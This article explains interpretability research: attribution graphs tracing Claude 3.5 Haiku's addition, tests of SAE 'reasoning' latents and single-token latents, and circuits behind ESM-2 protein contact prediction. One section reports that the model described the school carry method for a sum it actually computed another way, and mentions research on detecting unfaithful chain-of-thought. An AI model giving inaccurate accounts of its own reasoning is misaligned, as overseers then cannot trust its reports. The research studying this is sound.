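At the equals sign, the model works on the sum along several paths at once. One path estimates the size of the answer. Latents for adding something near 57 feed a latent that responds when a number near 36 is added to a number near 60, and this activates a latent for sums near 92. Another finds the last digit. Latents for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activate a latent for that pair of endings, which activates a latent for sums ending in 5. Another path, of intermediate precision, narrows down the size.

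The latents for "near 92" and "ends in 5" then both support the answer 95. Neither property determines the answer alone, since 91 is also near 92 and 45 also ends in 5. But numbers ending in 5 are ten apart, so the estimate of size only has to be within 5 of the true sum. The estimate of 92 is 3 away from 95 and 7 away from 85, the next closest number ending in 5.

Like many people, the model has memorised the sums of single digits. But its size path approximates the answer without first working out the last digit, whereas the written method taught in schools leaves the tens until last because they may need a carry from the ones.

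Ameisen and colleagues compare the latent for the pair 6 and 9 to an entry in a lookup table, and they give a mathematical reason why the model needs such a step. A latent adds up its inputs and becomes active if the total passes a threshold. If it reads the two numbers $a$ and $b$ directly, its total has the form $f(a,b) = u(a) + v(b) + c$, and therefore

$$f(1,4) + f(2,3) = f(1,3) + f(2,4).$$

Suppose the latent is meant to detect sums equal to 5. If the totals for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 both pass the threshold, the total for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4 must pass it too, so the latent will respond to at least one wrong sum. The model can avoid this by first detecting particular pairs and then combining the pairs that give the same result. The latents for numbers ending in 5 do receive input from one latent for 6 and 9 and another for 7 and 8.

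The latent for 6 and 9 is also active in text that contains no written sum. In a citation of the journal *Polymer*, volume 36, the model has to predict the year 1995, which is the volume number plus 1959, the year before the journal's first volume. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced this latent with the one for 9 and 9, the model's prediction changed to 1998. The model therefore uses the same step for different purposes, but the researchers do not know how it recognises that a citation requires addition.

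### The method the model describes

The researchers also asked the model for the sum in one word and then asked how it got the answer. It described the school method of adding 6 and 9 to get 15, carrying the 1, then adding 3, 5 and 1 to get 9. When they mapped the steps leading to 95 in this conversation, they found the same latents as before.

Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain sums separately from learning to do them. It learned to explain them by imitating explanations in its training data, which describe the school method, and to do them through whatever changes to its weights made the right answer more likely. Nothing in training required the explanation to match the computation. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) maps the computation behind selected sentences of a model's written reasoning to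 detect this kind of mismatch.

### How the researchers made the map

A transcoder predicts an MLP's output from its input, using a few latents at a time, whereas an SAE reconstructs an activation. Researchers can then trace connections between latents without going through the MLP's neurons, each of which may help represent many features because of superposition.

Ameisen and colleagues used a cross-layer transcoder, in which a latent reads the activation at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs at that layer and every later one. If $x^\ell$ is the activation entering the MLP at layer $\ell$, the latents $a^\ell$ and the predicted output $\hat y^\ell$ are

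$$a^\ell = \text{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^\ell x^\ell), \qquad \hat y^\ell = \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{k \to \ell} a^k.$$

JumpReLU sets a number to zero unless it exceeds a threshold. As with an SAE, training balances the reconstruction error against a penalty on active latents. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) explains that separate transcoders for each layer would tend to learn the same feature repeatedly, whereas a cross-layer transcoder can represent it once. The largest cross-layer transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million latents, with about 235 active at each token.

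Replacing all the MLPs with the transcoder's predictions gives a replacement model. The replacement for a small 18-layer research model chose the same next token as the original on 50 percent of test prompts. The researchers used only prompts that the original had completed correctly with less than 80 percent confidence, which left out the easiest cases. They don't report this figure for Claude 3.5 Haiku, whose transcoder had a reconstruction error of 21.7 percent, compared with 11.5 percent for the research model.

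A replacement that is wrong half the time would be a poor guide to the original, so the researchers corrected it for each prompt they studied. They added back the difference between the transcoder's prediction and the true MLP output at every layer and token. They also fixed the attention weights at their values in the original model. The corrected version gives exactly the same output as the original, but this isn't evidence that the explanation is right, because the corrections would force a match however poor the transcoder was.

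Fixing the attention weights and a rescaling step makes the connections between latents linear. The effect of latent $s$ on latent $t$ is

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t},$$

where $a_s$ is the activity of $s$ and $w_{s \to t}$ is the strength of the connection on this prompt. The total input to $t$ is the sum of all such effects. Drawing them as arrows gives an attribution graph, which runs from the input tokens through the active latents to the output. The corrections appear in it as error nodes. They have arrows going out but none coming in, because nobody knows what produced them.

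Even a short prompt can give a graph with millions of arrows. To decide which parts to keep, the researchers take the absolute size of each arrow and rescale the arrows into each node so that they sum to one. If $M$ is the resulting table of connections, $M^2$ gives the strength of all two-step paths, $M^3$ of all three-step paths, and so on. The total influence of each node on every other is

$$M + M^2 + M^3 + \dots = (I - M)^{-1} - I.$$

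With the usual settings, dropping the least influential nodes makes the graph about ten times smaller but loses about 20 percent of the behaviour it explains. Hundreds of nodes often remain. The researchers then label the latents and group similar ones by hand, so the simple diagram of the two routes to 95 depends partly on their judgement.

### What the interventions support

The graph describes the replacement model, so the researchers tested it by changing latents' contributions in the original model. They reversed the sign of each group's activity and measured the effect on the other groups and on the answer. Suppressing the latents for a number ending in 6 also suppressed the rest of the last-digit path but left the size path mostly intact. The model then confidently answered 98, as if it had added 9 and 9 to get the last digit. Suppressing the latents for the size of the two numbers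 disrupted the size path but not the last-digit path.

The answer 98 is consistent with the school method, because 9 + 9 also carries a 1. The size path barely changed when the researchers disrupted the last digit, which is better evidence against that method. If suppressing 6 makes the model use 9 twice, suppressing 9 should make it use 6 twice and answer 92, but it answered 91.

These experiments show that the answer depends on the paths in the graph, but not that those paths are enough to produce it. Ameisen and colleagues chose not to measure whether their simplified diagrams were sufficient, because the diagrams leave out necessary but routine parts, such as latents that only detect that the prompt contains a sum.

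The interventions are also a fairly easy test to pass. The researchers usually changed several latents at once and chose the range of layers where this had the greatest effect. They kept the attention weights fixed, so they could not see effects that depend on changes in attention. In a broader test, the influence of one latent on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of deleting the first latent in the original model, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The corrected replacement and the original model responded similarly one layer after an intervention, but the differences grew considerably over later layers.

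The cross-layer transcoder itself creates another problem. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* tested one on a small logical network whose steps were known. The transcoder replaced a multi-step computation with a sum of one-step computations that gave the same results. The usual penalty on active latents can encourage this, because an early latent that writes directly to a later layer may make another latent there unnecessary. The study also offers preliminary evidence of similar discrepancies in real language models.

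Ameisen and colleagues had noticed a related effect with a prompt that pairs Zagreb with Croatia and asks what goes with Copenhagen. Separate transcoders for each layer showed Copenhagen and Denmark latents activating each other over several layers, but the cross-layer transcoder left out these steps. The addition graph may likewise show fewer steps than the model takes, although the argument about pairs suggests that at least one intermediate step is real.

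Other studies of language models support the broad account of addition. Ameisen and colleagues report that Nikankin and colleagues had already found neurons that act as rough rules about the size and last digits of a sum. Kantamneni and Tegmark described addition in terms of waves that repeat every 2, 5, 10 or 100 numbers. Their description overlaps with the latents but leaves some out, such as one for answers beginning with 9. The latents may not be the simplest way to divide up the computation.

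### How often the method gives an answer

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The examples they published are successes, and they say even these capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. Addition is also easier than most of the problems they studied, because testing a latent on the full set of sums shows what it does. When Ameisen and colleagues labelled the latents from ordinary text alone, they made numerous mistakes, such as labelling the latent for 6 and 9 as one that detects sums ending in 5. There is no complete set of inputs that would expose such an error in a latent that seems to represent a harmful request.

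Many failures come from holding the attention weights fixed. In a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later reaches the word "Aunt" again, the model predicts "Sally". The graph shows that this prediction comes from the earlier "Sally", but not why the model attended to that word. Researchers had already explained how small models complete repeated text, so here the newer method reveals less than the older one. Similarly, when a multiple-choice question asks what year the Second World War ended, the graph traces the answer "B" to the letter beside 1945 but leaves out the step in which the model identifies 1945 as correct.

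In other cases the transcoder misses the important part of the computation. When the researchers gave the model a request for malicious code with scrambled spelling, almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node, so they could not find out what had triggered the refusal. A graph also omits inactive latents, even though their inactivity can matter. For example, the latents that represent being unable to answer a question are active by default, and recognising a famous name suppresses them. If the model then invents an answer, part of the explanation is that these latents are inactive, which the graph doesn't show.

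Researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind published replications and extensions of the method on Neuronpedia, a website for exploring latents. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applied the method to Gemma-3-4b-it, a small Google model from 2025 that handles both images and text. The paper used a separate transcoder for each layer, and human experts still had to derive the final circuits from the graphs.

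### Whether reasoning latents respond to reasoning

If a few numbers can mislead people about what a latent does, labels like "reasoning" deserve more suspicion. Several studies have looked for reasoning latents by comparing a model's activity on step-by-step solutions with its activity on other text. But the solutions also contain more words such as "wait" and "therefore", and a latent might respond only to those.

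Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested this on six openly available models in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* For each of 22 combinations of model, layer and reasoning dataset, they selected the 100 latents whose activity differed most between reasoning text and general web text. They then took web text that contained no reasoning and inserted words or short phrases that strongly activated a latent, adding only three words in the simplest version.

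Between 45 and 90 percent of the selected latents responded to at least one kind of insertion, counting effects as small as 0.2 standard deviations. In the 14 combinations fully broken down in the main paper, between 23 and 66 percent of latents showed a large effect of at least 0.8 standard deviations.

From each combination, Ma and colleagues took up to 20 latents that did not respond to inserted words. They had Gemini 3 Pro, a Google language model, guess what each latent detected and write examples to prove the guess wrong. One kind of example contained no reasoning but had to activate the latent to at least half its highest level on the original reasoning text. The other kind reworded a passage that had strongly activated the latent but kept its reasoning, and had to reduce the latent's activity below 5 percent of that highest level. Gemini could try up to ten times.

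None of the 248 latents qualified as a genuine reasoning latent, and the procedure rejected 236 of them with high confidence. Many responded to phrases such as "Let's break down" or to formal academic wording. The standard was strict, because a few counterexamples could disqualify a latent that was usually active during reasoning. Ma and colleagues also acknowledge that a model could spread reasoning over many latents, which a test of single latents would miss.

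They offer a mathematical reason to expect this. Suppose an activation consists of a fixed cue, such as the word "wait", and a part that varies with the content of the reasoning:

$$h = a\,v_1 + b\,g,$$

where $v_1$ is the direction of the cue and $g$ is random, spread evenly over $k-1$ other directions, with an average squared length of 1. Give the SAE a perfect dictionary, with one latent for each direction and all directions at right angles. The standard penalty with weight $\lambda$ then moves every coordinate towards zero by $\lambda/2$ and removes any smaller than that.

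With $a = b = 1$, $\lambda = 0.5$ and 100 directions for the varying part, the cue falls from 1 to 0.75 and keeps 56 percent of its squared length. The coordinates of the varying part are typically around 0.1, well below the cut-off of 0.25, so almost all of them vanish. Ma and colleagues prove that the average squared length that survives is at most

$$b^2 \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\; \frac{e^{-u^2/2}}{u}, \qquad u = \frac{\lambda\sqrt{k-1}}{2b},$$

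which is 1.4 percent in this example. A real SAE could learn latents for common combinations of directions, and real reasoning is not random noise, so the calculation shows only how an SAE could keep the cue and lose the rest.

The researchers also amplified three of the latents in Gemma 3 12B and measured its accuracy on hard mathematics and science questions. None of the three improved accuracy, and one reduced it on the science questions from 37.9 to 13.6 percent, although the paper's abstract describes the changes as minimal. The added vector was twice as large as the latent's greatest normal activity, so it may simply have disrupted the model.

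### Whether deleting a latent changes the output

When a latent responds to a single word, there is little room for disagreement about its meaning. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested whether models depend on such latents. They found these latents by comparing each latent's direction with the lists of numbers the model uses to represent its tokens. They then subtracted each single-word latent's contribution wherever it was active and measured how much the model's score for that latent's word as the next token changed. As a control, they deleted other latents with similar activity.

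The researchers ran this test at all or nearly all layers for seven combinations of model and SAE type. In 178 of the 208 layers, deleting single-word latents lowered the word's score significantly more than deleting the controls. Deletions in early layers mainly disrupted the layers that followed, while those in late layers changed the output more directly.

"Necessary" is a strong word for most of these effects. For nouns other than names, which made up about half the latents, deletion lowered the score by 0.063 on average, which reduces the word's odds relative to any other word by about 6 percent. For numbers, the drop was 0.522, which reduces the odds by about 41 percent. The experiment measured the score for the latent's own word, not how well the model predicted the word that actually came next.

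Cho and colleagues found larger differences between types of SAE. With SAEs from the LlamaScope collection, the word's rank among the model's predictions stayed within about twice its original value in 96 to 98 percent of cases. With most SAEs from the GemmaScope collection, this happened in 62 to 71 percent. The rest of the model thus seemed to replace the LlamaScope latents more easily.

The paper's abstract presents this as a contrast on the same base model, but the full-depth tests used LlamaScope on models from the Llama family and GemmaScope on Gemma models, so the models themselves could account for some of the gap. In comparisons within a single model, which are more informative, the effect of a deletion also depended on the type of SAE. When the researchers changed only the function that decides which latents are active, the difference was the reverse of the one between the published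 SAEs, so something else in the training must also matter, such as the data or the size of the dictionary. Someone who finds that a latent affects a model's output should test a similar latent from another SAE before assuming it does the same.

### Whether a full explanation is the right aim

Results like these have led some researchers to doubt that models can be explained from their parts upwards. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argue that a large model's mechanisms probably can't be described briefly enough for a person to understand. They recommend starting from patterns across many activations, which researchers can find and control without knowing what each part does.

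The addition study gives this argument some support. Lindsey and colleagues say that their most consistent finding is the model's complexity, and that only an overwhelmingly large graph could describe its mechanisms faithfully. Even their account of one two-digit sum leaves out error nodes, attention and most of the active latents. If an explanation must let people predict what a model will do on any input, graphs for single prompts fall far short.

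In 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested whether sparse autoencoders (SAEs) helped with a practical task, training probes to detect harmful intent in users' prompts. Probes that used SAE latents performed worse than ordinary linear probes on the activations, especially on prompts unlike the training examples. The team reduced its work on SAEs and later that year argued that interpretability research should be judged by measurable progress on practical problems.

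In this test, the researchers already knew which property they wanted to detect. Lindsey and colleagues accept that simple tools such as linear probes may be enough once someone has a hypothesis. But they argue that finding the hypothesis is often the hardest part, and that an explanation can help with this even if it covers little of the model.

The researchers' best example comes from poetry. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a line ending in "grab it" and asked for a rhyming next line. They expected the model to choose the last word only when it reached the end of that line, but the graph showed latents for "rabbit" and "habit" already active at the line break. When they suppressed "rabbit" there, the model wrote a different line ending in "habit". Suppressing the latents at other positions had no such effect. The researchers found latents for planned words in only about half the poems they examined,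 but one clear case is enough to show that the model can plan a rhyme.

This example doesn't establish that attribution graphs are the most efficient way to make discoveries. The researchers did not record their expectations in advance, and they say their judgement of what was surprising is subjective. When a graph works, a trained person can often understand the overall picture within one or two hours. That estimate excludes confirming the picture with experiments, training the transcoder, and working on the roughly three quarters of prompts that gave no satisfying account. Lindsey and colleagues expect better tools to replace cross-layer transcoders. They also warn that their method could easily miss a dangerous mechanism, so a search that finds nothing is only weak evidence that a model is safe.

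## How ESM-2 predicts which amino acids touch

Two amino acids that are far apart in a protein's sequence can lie side by side once the chain folds. Biologists call such a pair a contact, and a map of all the contacts largely determines the protein's shape. ESM-2 is a family of protein language models from Meta, with between 8 million and 15 billion weights. The models were trained only to fill in hidden amino acids, yet they can predict a protein's contacts from one sequence. Researchers can check these predictions against structures measured in laboratories, though they cannot test every possible protein the way they could test a model that does addition on every two-digit sum. They can also compare ESM-2 with an older statistical method whose steps are all known.

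### Why touching positions change together

A protein's relatives in other species usually fold into much the same shape, although many of their amino acids differ. Suppose a positively charged lysine touches a negatively charged glutamate. A mutation that turns the glutamate into a second lysine puts two positive charges together and may upset the fold. If the first lysine then mutates to glutamate, the attraction returns. Sequences with both changes are more likely to survive than sequences with only one, so the two positions coevolve. Biologists look for coevolution by lining up related sequences in an alignment, with one row per protein and one column per position, and finding columns that vary together.

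Columns can also vary together without touching. Describe each of three positions by a single number, and suppose that position 2 touches both of the others, with a correlation of 0.8 each time. If position 2 is the only link between positions 1 and 3, their correlation is 0.64. Inverting the table of correlations separates the direct links from the indirect one:

$$C = \begin{pmatrix}1&0.8&0.64\\0.8&1&0.8\\0.64&0.8&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad C^{-1}\approx\begin{pmatrix}2.78&-2.22&0\\-2.22&4.56&-2.22\\0&-2.22&2.78\end{pmatrix}.$$

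The zero means that once position 2 is known, positions 1 and 3 give no further information about each other. For a real alignment, researchers write each amino acid as twenty numbers, with a 1 for the kind present and 0 for the rest. They compute the covariances, add a small constant to the diagonal to keep the estimate stable, and invert the result. This gives a table $W$ with 20 × 20 couplings between the possible amino acids for each pair of positions. Researchers have compared ESM-2 with this linear model.

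A model can lower its masked-prediction loss by learning the same couplings. Suppose two touching positions hold lysine and glutamate in half of a family's sequences, and glutamate and lysine in the other half. If one position is hidden and the model ignores its partner, the best it can do is give each option a probability of 0.5, for a loss of 0.69. If it uses the partner, it can predict the hidden amino acid with certainty, which reduces the loss to zero. Because ESM-2 receives one sequence and no alignment, any information it uses about the protein's relatives must be stored in its weights.

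Researchers first noticed contacts in the attention of protein models, where some heads gave their largest weights to pairs of positions that touch. Thorstenson (2026), in *Protein contacts are already in the attention*, reports that Bhattacharya and colleagues traced most of this signal in one model to 6 of its 480 heads. Thorstenson also used ten proteins of known structure to choose ten heads in ESM-2, then averaged those heads to get a good contact map. These results show which heads contacts can be read from, but not how the model works out which positions to connect.

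### Physics, stored families or stored motifs

*Protein language models learn evolutionary statistics of interacting sequence motifs* (Zhang, Wayment-Steele and colleagues, 2024) compared three explanations. ESM-2 might have learned the physics of folding and use it to predict how any chain folds. It might instead store the couplings of each protein family separately, recognise the family and look up the contacts. Or it might store couplings between pairs of short sequence patterns, called motifs, and reuse them wherever both motifs occur the right distance apart, even in unrelated proteins.

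Earlier evidence suggested that ESM-2 had not learned the physics of folding. Predictions based on ESM-2 are better for proteins with many relatives in the training data, but the physics doesn't depend on how many relatives a protein has. Zhang and colleagues also tested splice isoforms, which are alternative versions of a protein that a cell makes by joining the pieces of a gene's message differently. They chose 18 isoforms in which splicing disrupts a region that normally folds as a unit.

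One of them is a version of myoglobin, the oxygen-storing protein in muscle, that lacks two helices. ESMFold, which predicts three-dimensional structures from ESM-2's activations, predicted that the rest of the protein would keep almost exactly the shape it has in the complete protein, with a typical deviation of 0.81 ångströms, less than the width of an atom. The predicted structure exposes water-repelling amino acids in a cleft that the missing helices would have filled. Proteins normally bury such amino acids, so the structure is improbable. ESMFold made similar predictions for many of the other isoforms, often with high confidence.

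One weakness of the test is that nobody had measured the isoforms' real structures, so their failure to fold is only expected. AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's structure predictor, also made the same mistake, even though it takes an alignment as input. In addition, ESMFold includes a folding trunk, a large component trained on known structures. *Structure, Not Sequence* (2026), which studies the trunk with sparse autoencoders (SAEs), reports that relations between amino acids are much easier to read from the trunk's activations than from ESM-2's alone. The mistake could therefore arise partly in the trunk. To study ESM-2 by itself, Zhang and colleagues needed to extract contacts from it without training anything on structures.

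### Reading contacts from mutations

Their method, the categorical Jacobian, measures how a mutation at one position changes the model's predictions everywhere else. ESM-2 first processes the original sequence $x$ and gives each of the twenty amino acids a score at every position. The researchers then change position $i$ to amino acid $a$, run the model again and record the differences:

$$J[i,a,j,b] = f(x^{\,i \to a})[j,b] - f(x)[j,b].$$

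Here $f(x)[j,b]$ is the score for amino acid $b$ at position $j$. A protein of 200 amino acids requires 4,000 altered sequences and yields 16 million differences. An ordinary Jacobian measures the response to a tiny change in the input numbers, but with ESM-2 this predicted contacts less accurately than replacing the amino acid. The replacement method returns the couplings $W$ exactly when applied to the linear model, so researchers can compare $J$ and $W$ entry by entry.

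To turn $J$ into a contact map, the researchers subtract averages, make the table symmetric and reduce the 20 × 20 block for each pair of positions to one number:

$$m_{ij} = \sqrt{\sum_{a,b} J[i,a,j,b]^2}.$$

Some positions respond strongly to mutations almost anywhere. A last step subtracts the value that the totals for the two positions would lead one to expect:

$$c_{ij} = m_{ij} - \frac{\sum_k m_{kj}\,\sum_k m_{ik}}{\sum_{k,l} m_{kl}}.$$

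The pairs with the highest $c_{ij}$ are the predicted contacts.

Zhang and colleagues applied this method to 1,431 proteins of known structure, using the version of ESM-2 with 3 billion weights. For a protein of length $L$, they took the $L/2$ highest-scoring pairs of amino acids more than 24 positions apart and measured the fraction that touch. This precision averaged 0.80, compared with 0.67 for the linear model, fitted to an alignment of each protein's relatives, and 0.87 for ESM-2's contact head, a small classifier trained on known contacts with the model's attention as its input.

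These figures show that ESM-2's prediction at one position depends on which amino acids occupy the positions that touch it, which a probe could not establish. The entries of $J$ also resembled the linear model's couplings, and the resemblance grew with the size of ESM-2 before levelling off somewhere between 150 million and 3 billion weights. But the Jacobian only measures how the output changes with the input, so it can't show how ESM-2 computes its predictions from those amino acids.

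The test conditions were also favourable, because every protein had more than 1,000 known relatives, many of which were probably in ESM-2's training data. Thorstenson ran the categorical Jacobian on a smaller ESM-2, with 650 million weights, and got a precision of 0.733 on 200 of the same proteins. Precision fell to 0.369 on 29 proteins whose structures appeared after Meta had assembled the training data and which had no close match in a current sequence database. With the averaged attention heads, precision fell by a similar amount, to 0.459. The newer proteins may be harder to predict, and Thorstenson defined contacts slightly differently for the two sets, so the drop is an upper limit on how much familiar sequences raised the precision.

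Thorstenson also tested two ProGen2 models, which were trained on proteins by next-token prediction. The larger one scored only 0.112 with averaged heads and 0.056 with a form of the Jacobian. Training with context on both sides of a gap may make it easier for a model to represent pairs of positions, but ProGen2 also differs from ESM-2 in other ways.

### How much of the protein ESM-2 has to see

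A model could produce such a contact map by looking up whole families or by looking up pairs of motifs. To tell these apart, Zhang and colleagues hid most of the protein. They left visible two touching segments of 11 amino acids each, masked the rest and gradually revealed more, measuring at each step how much of the original prediction had returned:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\sum_{i,j} a_{ij} b_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} a_{ij}^2},$$

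where $a_{ij}$ is the contact probability with the full sequence visible and $b_{ij}$ the probability with part of it masked. They used the contact head, which is much faster than the Jacobian, and counted a contact as recovered when the score passed 0.5.

Amino acids next to the segments were roughly two and a half to three times as effective as amino acids scattered over the whole protein. If ESM-2 had to recognise the protein family, the same number of either should help about equally. When the segments were 50 to 100 positions apart, half of the pairs recovered with 22 neighbours visible on the outer side of each segment. When they were more than 100 positions apart, half recovered with 30.

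Recovery often came from making just one more neighbour visible beside each segment. In SusD, a protein that binds starch, two helices centred at positions 225 and 421 touch. ESM-2 predicted no contact between them when 13 neighbours were visible beside each segment, but the contact recovered completely when 14 were visible. Among the pairs more than 100 positions apart that recovered at all, 64 percent gained over 0.5 from one such step, compared with 82 percent for segments whose centres were 15 positions apart.

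Zhang and colleagues conclude that ESM-2 has learned which motifs tend to touch, given the distance between them. They support this by estimating how much the model would need to store. Couplings between all pairs of positions in 20,000 protein families, with 256 positions each, would take 261 billion numbers. Storing only the couplings for actual contacts, about four per position, would take 4 billion, which is close to the size at which ESM-2 stops improving much. Sharing motifs between families would reduce this further. The match is suggestive at best, because the estimate assumes one weight per coupling, and networks can store more features than they have dimensions.

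Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the unmasking experiment doesn't rule out the possibility that ESM-2 relies on stored protein families either. A continuous stretch of sequence may identify the family better than the same number of scattered amino acids. In some cases ESM-2 even predicted contacts in parts of the protein that were still masked, so it had retrieved information about more than the two visible segments.

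### Renaming the amino acids

The claim that ESM-2 has learned coevolution can mean that it stores couplings between particular amino acids, or that it has learned a general way to find positions that vary together. In *Protein Language Models Fail To Capture Contact Predictions Under Invariant Relabeling*, Batra and Keluskar (2026) describe a test that helps distinguish the two. They renamed the amino acids consistently, so that every alanine might become a tryptophan and every tryptophan a lysine. This changes the letters in an alignment but not which columns vary together, and Batra and Keluskar prove that the linear model predicts exactly the same contacts when fitted to the renamed alignment.

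When all twenty amino acid letters were renamed at random, the version of ESM-2 with 650 million weights kept an average of 1.5 percent of the top-ranked contacts it had predicted from the original sequences of nine proteins. When letters were exchanged only within groups of chemically similar amino acids, it kept 65.5 percent. The number of altered positions does not explain the difference. In cytochrome c, exchanges within groups changed 76 of 104 positions and preserved 70 percent of the contacts, while random substitutions at the same 76 positions preserved about 1 percent.

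Batra and Keluskar argue that high precision therefore cannot prove that a model computes contacts through coevolution. Their comparison with the linear model is somewhat uneven, because they refitted that model to the renamed sequences but did not retrain ESM-2. MSA Transformer, a protein model that reads an alignment when it makes its prediction, is a fairer comparison, and it kept only 15 percent. The result is good evidence that these models have not learned a procedure that works for any alphabet. It is still compatible with stored couplings, because a stored coupling between lysine and glutamate would be useless once both had other names.

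The exchanges within groups also show that ESM-2 does more than match exact strings. One renamed version of ubiquitin differed from the natural protein at 64 of 76 positions and does not occur in nature, yet the model kept about two thirds of its contacts. Protein G was an exception, as the model kept only 7 percent of its contacts. All nine proteins were short. Batra and Keluskar do not identify what inside the models causes the failure.

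### A circuit in two proteins

The sudden return of a contact suits activation patching because two almost identical inputs produce very different outputs. Nainani, Reimer and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic evidence that motif-gated domain recognition drives contact prediction*, applied patching to these jumps to look for the parts of ESM-2 responsible. They used the 650-million-weight version, for which other researchers had published SAEs, and searched Zhang and colleagues' proteins for two that show the jump in this smaller model.

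One protein was MetXA, a bacterial enzyme. Revealing one more amino acid on each side raised its recovery score from 0.02 to 0.58. The score here is the total contact probability as a share of its value for the full sequence. The other protein was TOP2, a yeast enzyme that untangles DNA. Revealing two more amino acids on each side raised its score from 0.06 to 0.86. Nainani and colleagues call the high-scoring input clean and the low-scoring one corrupted.

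The SAEs cover 8 of the model's 33 layers, with 4,096 latents each. A latent-token pair is one latent at one position, and a protein of about 400 amino acids has some 13 million of them. The researchers estimated how far the clean score would fall if each pair took its value from the corrupted run. Testing every pair separately would have taken too long, so they approximated the effects from how quickly the score changes with small changes in each pair's value. They then kept the most influential pairs and set all the others to their corrupted values. Keeping 70 percent of the clean score took 2,401 pairs (0.022 percent) in MetXA and 1,801 (0.015 percent) in TOP2.

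Those percentages make the circuits look smaller than they are. Each SAE activates only 64 latents at a position, so nearly all of the 13 million pairs are already zero, and the circuits contain about 1 percent of the active ones. The corrupted values also come from an input with all but two or four of the same visible amino acids. The circuits are therefore enough to produce the jump when the model already has most of the necessary information, which is a narrower result than predicting the contact from scratch.

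Nainani and colleagues examined the proteins that activated each latent most to find out what it does. At layer 4 they found latents that respond to short sequence patterns, or motifs. One becomes active two positions before an isoleucine, and in MetXA it became active at position 131 only when the isoleucine at 133 was visible. Many of these latents respond to a single amino acid at a fixed distance, which is simpler than what biologists usually call a motif. In layers 8 to 16 they found latents that respond to whole domains, which are parts of proteins that fold as a unit and recur in many families. One of these is active in proteins with the alpha/beta-hydrolase fold, including MetXA.

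To test whether the domain latents depend on the motif latents, the researchers set a motif latent to its corrupted value and recorded the resulting value of a domain latent. In a fresh clean run, they then set only the domain latent to this recorded value and measured how much the contact score fell. Four motif latents, including the one for isoleucine, affected the hydrolase latent in this way. Nainani and colleagues conclude that the early latents gate the later ones, so that the model detects the domain and predicts the contact once enough motifs are visible.

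They also tested the domain labels on thousands of other proteins by measuring how often a protein with the domain activates the latent more strongly than a protein without it. According to the paper's abstract, 18 of the 23 proposed detectors scored at least 0.95, where chance is 0.5. The body of the paper has 17, but the full list in its appendix supports 18.

The word "motif" makes this account sound more consistent with Zhang and colleagues' preferred explanation than it is. If neighbouring amino acids help because they let ESM-2 recognise a domain, then the model is doing something closer to looking up a protein family, which the unmasking experiment had not ruled out. ESM-2 might also use both methods, for different proteins or at different stages.

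### What the circuit leaves out

Nainani and colleagues measured how much their labels explain, one layer at a time, leaving the SAE's reconstruction error in place throughout. They first set all the latents in a layer to their corrupted values, so that only the error still carried information from the clean run. The latents have to account for the difference between the resulting score and the 70 percent threshold. The table gives the share of this difference that disappeared when the researchers removed the latents they had labelled.

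| Protein and layer | Score with SAE error alone | Threshold | Labelled pairs in the layer's circuit | Share of margin explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetXA, layer 4 | 0.027 | 0.40 | 10 of 30 | 35% |
| MetXA, layer 8 | 0.255 | 0.40 | 5 of 11 | 47% |
| MetXA, layer 12 | 0.156 | 0.40 | 8 of 50 | 38% |
| TOP2, layer 4 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 13 of 29 | 19% |
| TOP2, layer 8 | 0.59 | 0.60 | not analysed | – |
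| TOP2, layer 12 | 0.096 | 0.60 | 5 of 18 | 31% |
| TOP2, layer 16 | 0.11 | 0.60 | 6 of 25 | 16% |

More than half of the margin is unexplained in every layer. At layer 8 of TOP2, the part of the activations that the SAE failed to reconstruct nearly reaches the threshold alone, so the latents have almost nothing left to explain. Labels also cover few of the connections between latents. In MetXA, 316 connections account for about three quarters of the total strength between latents, but only 28 of them join two labeled latents.

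Some of the labels are also puzzling. At layer 8 of MetXA, removing the latent for the protein's own fold reduced the margin by 9.5 percent, while removing latents for domains that databases do not list for MetXA reduced it by 38 percent. Nainani and colleagues suggest that the model compares the protein with related folds. The latents may also respond to something these domains share with MetXA that the labels don't describe. The detectors for two of these domains, transketolase and DHFR, were among those that scored below 0.95.

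The largest gap in the explanation is how ESM-2 gets from recognising a domain to connecting two particular positions. The analysis stops at layer 16, but Thorstenson found that the attention heads most useful for reading contacts from the same model are mainly in layers 28 to 32. In the layers between, the model would have to turn a general fact about the protein into a prediction about one pair of segments, but what happens there is unknown. The researchers also studied only one task, in two proteins that they chose because the contact returns suddenly. ESM-2 may work differently on proteins whose contacts return gradually.

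*Induction Meets Biology* (2026) traced circuits for a different task, detecting segments that repeat within a protein, in two later models, ESM-3 and ESM-C. In ESM-C, about 25 percent of the model's components were needed to reproduce 85 percent of the behaviour. These components are much larger than latent-token pairs, so the percentage doesn't contradict Nainani and colleagues' figures, but a quarter of a model is hardly a compact explanation. The circuit for approximate repeats also worked on exact ones, but circuits found with exact repeats did not work on approximate ones. A circuit identified on tidy examples may therefore miss components the model uses for natural proteins.

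*Retrieval and competition* (2026) traced how the smallest ESM-2 predicts methionine, the amino acid with which most proteins begin. The model retrieves information from a special token that marks the start of the sequence, rather than relying on the masked position alone. This signal competes with other circuits whose strength varies along the protein, so the model may predict methionine confidently only because the competing circuits are weak at that position. If contact prediction works in a similar way, the model could suddenly recover a contact when one signal overtakes another, even if the evidence for that contact had been growing steadily. Nobody has shown that the methionine circuit exists in the larger versions of ESM-2.

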